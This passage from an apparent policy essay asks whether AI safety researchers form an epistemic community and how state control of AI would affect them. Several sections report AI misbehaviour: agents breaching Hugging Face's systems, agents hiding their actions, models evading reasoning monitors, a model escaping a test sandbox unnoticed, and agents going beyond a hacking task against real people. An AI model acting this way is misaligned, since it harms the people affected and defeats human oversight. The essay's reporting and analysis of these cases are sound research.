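| Credibility with the other side | Would foreign officials expect the same advice if it hurt the expert's own country? | The ozone treaty's science panel | American experts who wanted to revise the 1958 findings on test detection |

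Government jobs vary so much that an expert's employer is a poor guide to how freely they can share their work. A NASA scientist who studies the ozone layer can usually publish measurements and discuss them with colleagues abroad, while an engineer at a nuclear weapons laboratory can do much less of either, though both do the American government's work. A university physicist with a security clearance may have more in common with the engineer than with other professors. Several members of the ozone community worked for governments, and nobody seems to have thought this disqualified them.

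How much each condition matters depends on whom the experts have to persuade. To change their own government's policy, they mainly need access and the freedom to say unwelcome things. To give their governments compatible advice, experts in several countries also need shared evidence and contact with one another. Credibility with foreign officials matters most when experts have to convince them directly.

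A government post can give an expert better access to policymakers while reducing her independence and her foreign colleagues' trust in her work. Suppose a university chemist who studies a polluted river joins the environment ministry. She used to publish her measurements and compare them with those of chemists across the border. Now she can send a memo to the minister who will negotiate with the neighboring country, but she needs permission to travel, the ministry decides when to release her data, and she may lose her job if she publicly contradicts the minister. The chemists across the border know this and may wonder whether the minister's office has chosen which of her figures they see.

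The conditions also affect one another. Foreign colleagues have more reason to trust an expert who has sometimes disagreed with her own government, or whose data they can check. If her ministry forbids both dissent and data sharing, her credibility is likely to fall even if she is honest. But officials may confide in her only if they trust her not to repeat what she hears, so she can lose access by being too open.

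Experts who accept all the restrictions of a government job may still have little influence on what the government does. Haas notes that foreign ministries have often resisted technical ministries that entered their area of responsibility, and French scientists in the Mediterranean talks had to telephone the foreign ministry before agreeing to a compromise.

Working for the state therefore does not always end an expert's role in cooperation between states. It does so when a government uses its power to cut experts off from their colleagues abroad, or when foreign officials cannot tell the experts' own views from their government's instructions. Even then, the experts may keep their influence at home. Each government may then listen to capable advisers who have not tested their conclusions against those of their foreign colleagues, and use their advice to defend opposite policies, as in the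 dispute over growth hormones.

Governments can reduce this danger without giving up their experts. They can let experts attend some meetings in an individual capacity, as UNEP did in the Mediterranean, give them fixed terms, and allow them to publish their methods even when some of the data are secret. A government can withdraw most of these permissions when relations deteriorate, as the weapons scientists found in 2014. Routine exchanges of data may last longer. The 1996 test ban treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring system sends measurements to participating states, so government seismologists in rival countries can study the same records even if they are not allowed to meet.

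## Whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community

AI safety researchers have no shared records like those of the seismologists, because the companies that build the most capable models hold most of the evidence about those models. But the researchers have held regular international meetings since 2023, they advise several governments, and they give similar warnings. The field as a whole is too divided to be an epistemic community by Haas's four-part definition. The smaller group of people who attend the international dialogues and write the international assessments comes close enough to count as a weak one.

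Whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community depends partly on who belongs to the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that any project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that view, someone who studies biased hiring software is an AI safety researcher. Many people in the field, however, speak as if it dealt mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. The wider the definition, the less likely the field's members are to share beliefs about causes, so the conclusions below concern researchers who study severe harm from advanced AI.

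| Part of the definition | Verdict | Where they agree | Where they split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | Partly met | Current training does not guarantee intended behavior | How likely a disaster is, how soon, and what would prevent it |
| Principled beliefs | Met in general terms | People should keep control of AI | Who should have that control, and how much the distant future matters |
| Tests of validity | Partly met | Experiments that others can repeat | Forecasts and staged tests |
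| Policy aim | Met for modest measures | Testing, incident reports and more safety research | Whether to stop building more capable systems |

### Causes, severity and timing

The researchers agree most closely about training. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its answers score well, rather than writing rules for its behavior, and the model can come to score well in ways nobody intended. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations had set up the year before, applied this point to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The panel wrote, in a report quoted by the news outlet Rudaw, that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions."

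That summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's first short brief was about the incident. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

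Experts disagree, however, about the risk that people lose control of AI. According to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. They also disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

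Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and another that saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments persuades people, or because only people who are already worried look for them.

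Causal beliefs also include beliefs about what a policy would do, and AI safety researchers share fewer of these than ozone chemists did. Chemists who accepted that chlorine from CFCs destroyed ozone knew that making fewer CFCs would help. Two AI researchers can agree that training is unreliable, but if one expects developers to fix the faults as they appear and the other thinks no known method will work on much more capable systems, they would give a minister opposite advice.

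### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's culture

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, did the most to link the term "epistemic community" with AI safety. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Its founding ideas come from research on threats to human survival; from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; and from longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly.

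The method was descriptive. Ahmed and colleagues first traced where these ideas came from, and then examined four sites where members produce and spread knowledge:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

They illustrate the result with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the books it recommends, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models in order to reduce the danger from AI. The student's friends, reading, career advice and standards for good research may all come from the same network.

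Some critics mainly object that the culture of AI safety research fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other, and members who move into companies, universities and policy organizations carry the community's ideas with them. The community has also benefited from funding. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through a fund that dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community outlasted it.

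Ahmed and colleagues use "epistemic community" in a sociological sense, for a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. This covers roughly two of the four parts of Haas's definition. Members need not agree on causes or want the same policy, and no government has to listen to them, so a group could easily meet this definition without meeting Haas's. A prize competition interests Ahmed and colleagues because it shows what the group considers good work, whereas Haas would care about it only if the winning idea reached an official.

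One reply is that Haas's definition requires principled beliefs, so moral convictions do not in themselves discredit the advice. The field's funding has also changed. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and about half a dozen national bodies now support work that had depended largely on one donor. Finally, the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, and the fact that agents entered Hugging Face's systems, for example, does not depend on anyone's views about future generations.

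The criticism is still persuasive when applied to what researchers choose to study and how they interpret it. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study other communities, so their work cannot show that AI safety is more insular than, say, climate science or economics.

The international group shares a less specific set of values than the one they describe. Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, stressed at the launch of its first report that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm. His co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, warned that the forces driving AI forward will not deliver its benefits (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Both chairs and Xi Jinping can agree that people should stay in control of AI, but that principle leaves open which people should have control.

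### What counts as evidence

Much of the field developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and so left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. A forum post can draw expert criticism within hours, faster than a journal article can, but mostly from people who already read the forum.

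AI safety researchers' shared standards are firmest for experiments. They put a model in a staged situation, such as one in which it is about to be shut down, and record what it does. Another laboratory with access to the model can repeat the test. They find it harder to agree on what the result means for ordinary use. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, says that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a good test result weak evidence of how a model will behave outside the test.

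Researchers have no accepted way to test a forecast before its date arrives. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns policymakers that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Ozone scientists said much the same before 1987, but they could name the measurement that would settle the question, whereas AI researchers have not agreed on one.

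Speed is also a difficulty. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke points out that the climate panel takes six to seven years to produce an assessment, while the AI panel must report every year. The AI panel's short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and it released its brief on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version". Publishing this way is defensible in a field that moves so fast, but it makes the panel easier to criticize.

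### A shared aim, up to a point

Most AI safety researchers would support testing models before release, reporting incidents and spending more on safety research. They disagree about whether anyone should build much more capable systems. In October 2025 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Many other safety researchers work for companies that are trying to build it.

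The modest program that AI safety researchers agree on is enough to satisfy Haas's definition of an epistemic community. The American arms control experts also shared only a near-term aim. But their aim, limiting missile defenses, was a substantial measure, whereas a government could adopt everything AI safety researchers agree on without slowing AI development much.

### Rival experts

Experts on present harms disagreed with the UN panel about the Hugging Face incident. The panel treated it mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers had not intended. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) blame weak oversight, both by the company and of the environment in which the agents ran. They want governments to rely on corporate liability, which has a long record in other industries.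 They also ask why the panel chose this case first and object to its lack of openness.

The two sides disagree less than a reader would expect from the titles. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, and one of its members, Qinghua Lu, recommended incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as in aviation and medicine. They disagree about what will happen as agents improve. If liability makes companies isolate their agents properly, a misaligned agent can do little damage, and Tucker and colleagues are right about the remedy even if the panel is right about the cause. But the panel doubts that today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

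AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own field, and the links between the two fields are fragile. This makes it harder for either group to correct the other. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on Ahmed and colleagues, traces the fear of uncontrollable machines to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and suggests that existential risk is built into how people think about AI.

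A third group doubts that catastrophe is likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI, and they think restrictions could make matters worse by concentrating power. Their argument depends heavily on slow adoption, so it is weaker for accidents inside AI companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else has them.

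All three groups have recognized experts and defensible causal theories. A government that dislikes one group can therefore consult another, much as South African leaders could choose between two explanations of AIDS.

### Four international bodies

The researchers' ties across borders are unusually dense for such a young field:

| Body | Who takes part | Main employers | What they agreed | What governments did |
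|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Senior scientists and policy specialists, mainly Chinese and Western | Universities and research institutes | Red lines that AI systems should not cross | No treaty adopts the red lines |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | More than 100 people from 11 countries | Universities, AI companies, government institutes | Priorities for safety research | Singapore's government hosted the meeting |
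| International AI Safety Report, second edition, 2026 | More than 100 experts | Mostly universities and research institutes | A review of evidence, without policy recommendations | About 30 countries and international bodies backed it, but not the United States |
| UN scientific panel, from 2026 | 40 experts from 37 countries | Varied; four work mainly for large US technology companies | Yearly assessments and short briefs | Discussed AI governance in Geneva days after the first report |

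The Dialogues most resemble Pugwash. Bengio and Russell started them with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers about any of this. At the fourth, in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require safety assurances from developers and to make the red lines verifiable. Tsinghua is a state university, so some of the Chinese participants are public employees, as Soviet scientists at Pugwash were.

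*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025) came out of a meeting in April 2025. It sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Staff of rival American companies could endorse it alongside Chinese academics because it is an agreement about which questions to research. People who disagree about whether to build superintelligence can still agree that nobody knows how to measure its dangers properly. Because the document is limited to research questions, it does not tell governments what to prohibit.

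Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Britain's AI safety institute coordinated the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide the content. Governments don't approve the text line by line, as they do with the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so no government has accepted any particular sentence. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine in February 2026.

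The UN panel's members serve in an individual capacity, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Governments argued over how independent the panel should be. Developing countries wanted governments to be able to give it limited guidance, and they wanted a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any government influence. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he is not a neutral source on this dispute. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping large technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for them. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

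This group is fairly strong by Cross's measure of cohesion, since its members have similar training and meet often in small numbers. But the four bodies' membership overlaps a good deal. Bengio helped to start the Dialogues, was an author of the Singapore Consensus, chairs the Safety Report and is one of the UN panel's two chairs. Russell and Zhang also took part in more than one. Officials should therefore not count similar warnings from the four bodies as four independent findings.

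### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Unofficial dialogue between Americans and Chinese on military AI is older than any of these bodies. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast recorded in 2026, the former White House official R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue. The subjects included shared concerns about cyberattacks and biological threats that AI could make easier, and the prospects for new official talks.

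Official talks between the United States and China on AI stopped after a single round in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume them. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' argument that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. One can accept that argument without sharing any belief about the dangers of AI.

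In September, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese text, which refers to an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

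It is just as unclear where experts would come in. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the preparatory meeting in New York, where AI came up during trade talks led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The most promising opening for experts is an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, which trade officials cannot conduct without specialists. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to hold such an exchange.

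Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

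### What governments said and what they did

Experts' influence is easiest to find in the wording of declarations. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Researchers had used this language for years, but few governments had. In February 2025, just before the next major summit, Bengio presented the first full Safety Report in Paris and warned about the effects of a race between companies (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025). The summit's statement still contained little about catastrophe, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Parson argued that joint assessments of ozone limited what governments could credibly claim, but the Safety Report had not yet had that effect on AI.

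In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Weeks before that deadline, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

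Experts have had more effect on how governments carry out policies they have already chosen. Several governments set up AI safety institutes and hired researchers to run tests. In the European Union, independent experts including Bengio drafted the July 2025 code of practice, which tells developers how to comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. European politicians had passed the act a year earlier, so the experts were, in Dunlop's terms, supplying the means to an end that politicians had already set.

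California offers a clearer example of expert advice preceding policy, although it is not a sovereign state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But the case also shows the selection problem, because Newsom picked the advisers, and one of the leading ones, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the first bill.

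No national government has clearly changed its stated interest because of this community's advice. Britain comes closest. Its March 2023 policy paper on AI was mainly about encouraging innovation, but by November the government was hosting a summit on catastrophic risk. In between, leading scientists had issued public warnings and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the main AI companies. The companies may have mattered as much as the scientists, and ChatGPT's sudden popularity had alarmed many people who had heard from neither. Part of the change was also later reversed. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, though it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration partly because, it said, the text did not do enough on national security.

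The evidence that the researchers influenced China is weaker. Xi's call for AI to stay under human control resembles the Dialogues' statements, but the Chinese government had already published that position in October 2023, the month of the first Dialogue. The Dialogues therefore cannot have produced it, though Chinese scientists may have advised their government before then.

The dates only weakly support the most tempting example of these researchers' influence, the American shift of 2026. The government agreed to talks in May, before the Hugging Face incident, and Bessent was already pressing for an incident channel during the weekend before the UN panel published its brief on September 21. Earlier warnings may have helped make the shift possible, and the incident may have made officials more receptive, as Haas would expect of a shock. But *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes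 that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and Berkowitz reports that his stated interest was still to beat China.

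## AI safety experts under state control of AI development

If governments took more control of AI development, AI safety researchers could probably keep part of their role in cooperation between states, but not if they all worked inside a secret state project. By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had nationalized a frontier AI developer, but both governments had considerable power over developers. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny its foreign employees access to its most capable models. Rules on secrecy and contact can therefore change the experts' position even if the companies stay private.

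### Who wants nationalization

In the United States, people with very different politics want the state to own at least part of the leading AI companies. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would make the largest ones hand half their stock to a public fund, which would give citizens dividends, votes and seats on company boards. Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately suggested a government stake to officials. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, puts it at 5% of each leading company. No deal seems to have followed. A 5% stake would be too small to let the government direct a company's research, though a fund with half the stock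 and seats on the board might be able to.

Others want full public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that if investors give up on the two companies, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want a few rich owners to control it. These two arguments could produce very different workplaces. A laboratory run for the public benefit would have good reason to publish its research, but a government that believed it was running a weapons program would keep most of its research secret.

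The opponents are just as varied. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to government equity stakes as well as outright ownership because officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He would rather address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

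### Control without ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes owning an AI company from controlling it. It argues that the US government mainly wants control over uses that affect national security and could get it without buying any companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American control will grow in three stages. The government would first learn what developers are doing, then set conditions on who may use their models, and finally bring the companies into classified work. Outright nationalization would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

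Parts of all three stages already exist. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers share their safety test results with the government. In an order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, but The Cairo Review reports that several executives believe officials expect it. Earlier that year, Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over military use of the company's models. Anthropic accepted classified work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to set such limits.

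### The June order on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable is the public version and has safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos, which only selected organizations could use, has some of those safeguards removed. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

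Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the problem narrow, said that other public models could find the same software flaws, and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear technical grounds. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, so outsiders cannot easily tell who was right.

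In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed trusted cybersecurity users to regain access to Mythos, while Fable remained unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On June 30, after a review, the department lifted the remaining limits (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The dispute had lasted 18 days.

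The US government imposed the order on Anthropic, a private company, in a single evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The rule on employees matters most for safety researchers. The weapons scientists whose governments stopped them from meeting in 2014 could still work in their own countries, but a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic lost access to the model and so could no longer test it.

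The order's wording also covered British officials. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, so experts from a close ally could have lost access as suddenly as those from a rival. The damage evidently did not last, because the institute tested a later version of Mythos before its release in November.

### The network of AI safety institutes

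AI safety institutes show how government experts can work alongside private developers. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

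The network works mostly on methods of measurement. In a pilot test, members used two similar software packages for evaluating models, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. In 2025 they ran further joint tests, including one on AI agents. The aim, as with the pollution laboratories around the Mediterranean, is to make results from different countries comparable. But the network's members are mostly friendly states, so its record is limited evidence of whether rivals could do this.

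In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Some countries also cooperate bilaterally. In 2026 UK AISI agreed with Australia's institute to share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI.

#### How new governments changed the institutes

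The American institute began under Biden, and Trump's return to office put its future in doubt. The US delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 did not include it. In May, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), a draft press release gave it a new name but largely the same duties, including work with other countries. In June, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which left out the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, but he also wanted the center to keep AI systems secure. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory.

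By October 2026 the body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up a center for AI security and innovation. Establishing the center in law would make it harder for the next administration to redesign, although Congress would still control its budget.

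Britain's institute changed less. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after taking office in July 2024. In 2025 Labour changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security", which moved the emphasis toward crime and national security. The institute now works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defense science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But it still studies whether people could lose control of AI, and it calls itself the largest government team in the field.

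The two histories suggest that a new government can change an institute's emphasis more easily than it can replace its expertise. An institute that only tests models can survive such a change, but a policy aim is more vulnerable because a minister can drop it without disputing any test results.

### What British government researchers can publish

On December 2, 2026, UK AISI published unfavorable findings about two of the world's leading AI companies. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that developers often use one AI system to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), names the staff who wrote it and states that "alignment is not solved".

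According to a news report from Beijing, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little if the model does not need to write any.

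The researchers also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

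Government employees were thus free to name two companies' products, publish unflattering numbers and say that a central problem of the field remains unsolved. A Chinese news site covered the findings in detail the next morning, so Chinese researchers could read them without meeting the British team. But the report gives only a code name, DERWENT, for the newest model tested. The institute did not disclose which company owns the model, and outsiders have trouble repeating the test without knowing the model's name.

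The institute has also disclosed its own failures. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind, and on October 1 UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described what it had changed and what remained to be done. This is some evidence that the institute is open about mistakes that embarrass the government as well as those that embarrass a company.

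The AI Security Institute's staff are more reserved about policy. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that the institute's first report on trends in AI was "not intended to make policy recommendations". In October 2026 the institute set out the technical practices it considered most urgent, but it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. Like the scientists who write the climate panel's reports, its researchers write much more about causes than about what governments should do.

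At least in Britain, researchers who joined the government are still part of the wider research community. The institute's staff interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, campaign groups and universities for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), which predicted many of the problems in the December report. They presented the paper on LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, and advertised jobs in the same post.

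However, the institute tests other organizations' products. If Britain owned a frontier AI developer, the same report would be about a state program that ministers had risked public money on. The August incident suggests that the institute might still publish, but a failed national project would be much more embarrassing than a failed test.

### How China takes part

Many of the Chinese scientists in international discussions of AI safety already work for state universities or academies. They have still taken part in the expert dialogues, the joint research priorities agreed in Singapore and the UN panel. China was also one of the 30 countries that backed the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, academies and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which acts as a counterpart to other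 countries' AI safety institutes. A think tank under the industry ministry has also drawn up safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers have signed.

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and kept that position until at least 2022. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and co-authorship does not show that a paper influenced either government.

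China's leading AI companies are private or partly private. The Cairo Review describes the government's approach as "state steering", through rules on registering models, purchasing and access to computing power, and through informal instructions. China could take over a company more easily than the United States could, but it has less need to and might lose the company's best engineers. The same commentary finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with operations against China.

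The Chinese case shows that state employees can take part in international expert work. It is weaker evidence that they can disagree with their government. The Dialogues' warnings about keeping AI under human control match China's official position, so Chinese scientists have had little occasion to contradict it. We would learn more if they publicly endorsed a limit that their government opposed.

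### When contact passes on capability

AI safety researchers often know how to build the systems they study, so what they tell a foreign colleague may help a rival build them too. By contrast, an Egyptian chemist who learned a better way to measure mercury could not use that knowledge to gain power over France.

The clearest example is a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of those they prefer. It makes harmful answers less likely, but also makes the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a government may not want to share safety research that improves performance in this way. They identify four dangers in cooperation between rivals. It could help everyone build more capable systems, help the rival in particular, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance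 by hiding a weakness in shared software. They then examine four areas of research:

| Area | What the experts would do | Main danger | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Agree on procedures, such as what counts as an AI incident | Countries may push standards that favor their own companies | Less challenging |
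| Infrastructure | Share computers and software for safety research | A rival can use them to build stronger systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | Tests on weapons may reveal secret knowledge | More challenging |

Verification is safer because it can be limited to what both sides already know. If an inspector asks what data went into a model, a rival may learn something from the answer. If the developer has already declared the data, the inspector only needs to confirm or reject the claim. The Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed countries to fly over one another's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are safer because they mostly consist of existing knowledge.

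The ratings are based on the researchers' analysis of each area, not on records of leaks from past projects. They also measure danger but not benefit, so an area that looks safe may not be the most helpful. Tests for dangerous abilities are among the things governments most want to know about, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected in November falls in one of the more difficult areas. Bucknall and colleagues do not recommend avoiding such work. Sharing general testing software such as Inspect, for example, reveals little.

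Nuclear experts found some ways around the same problem. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. An AI safety technique that could be explained without revealing anything important about the models would also be worth sharing, but many current techniques involve changing how a developer trains its models.

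### Three arrangements compared

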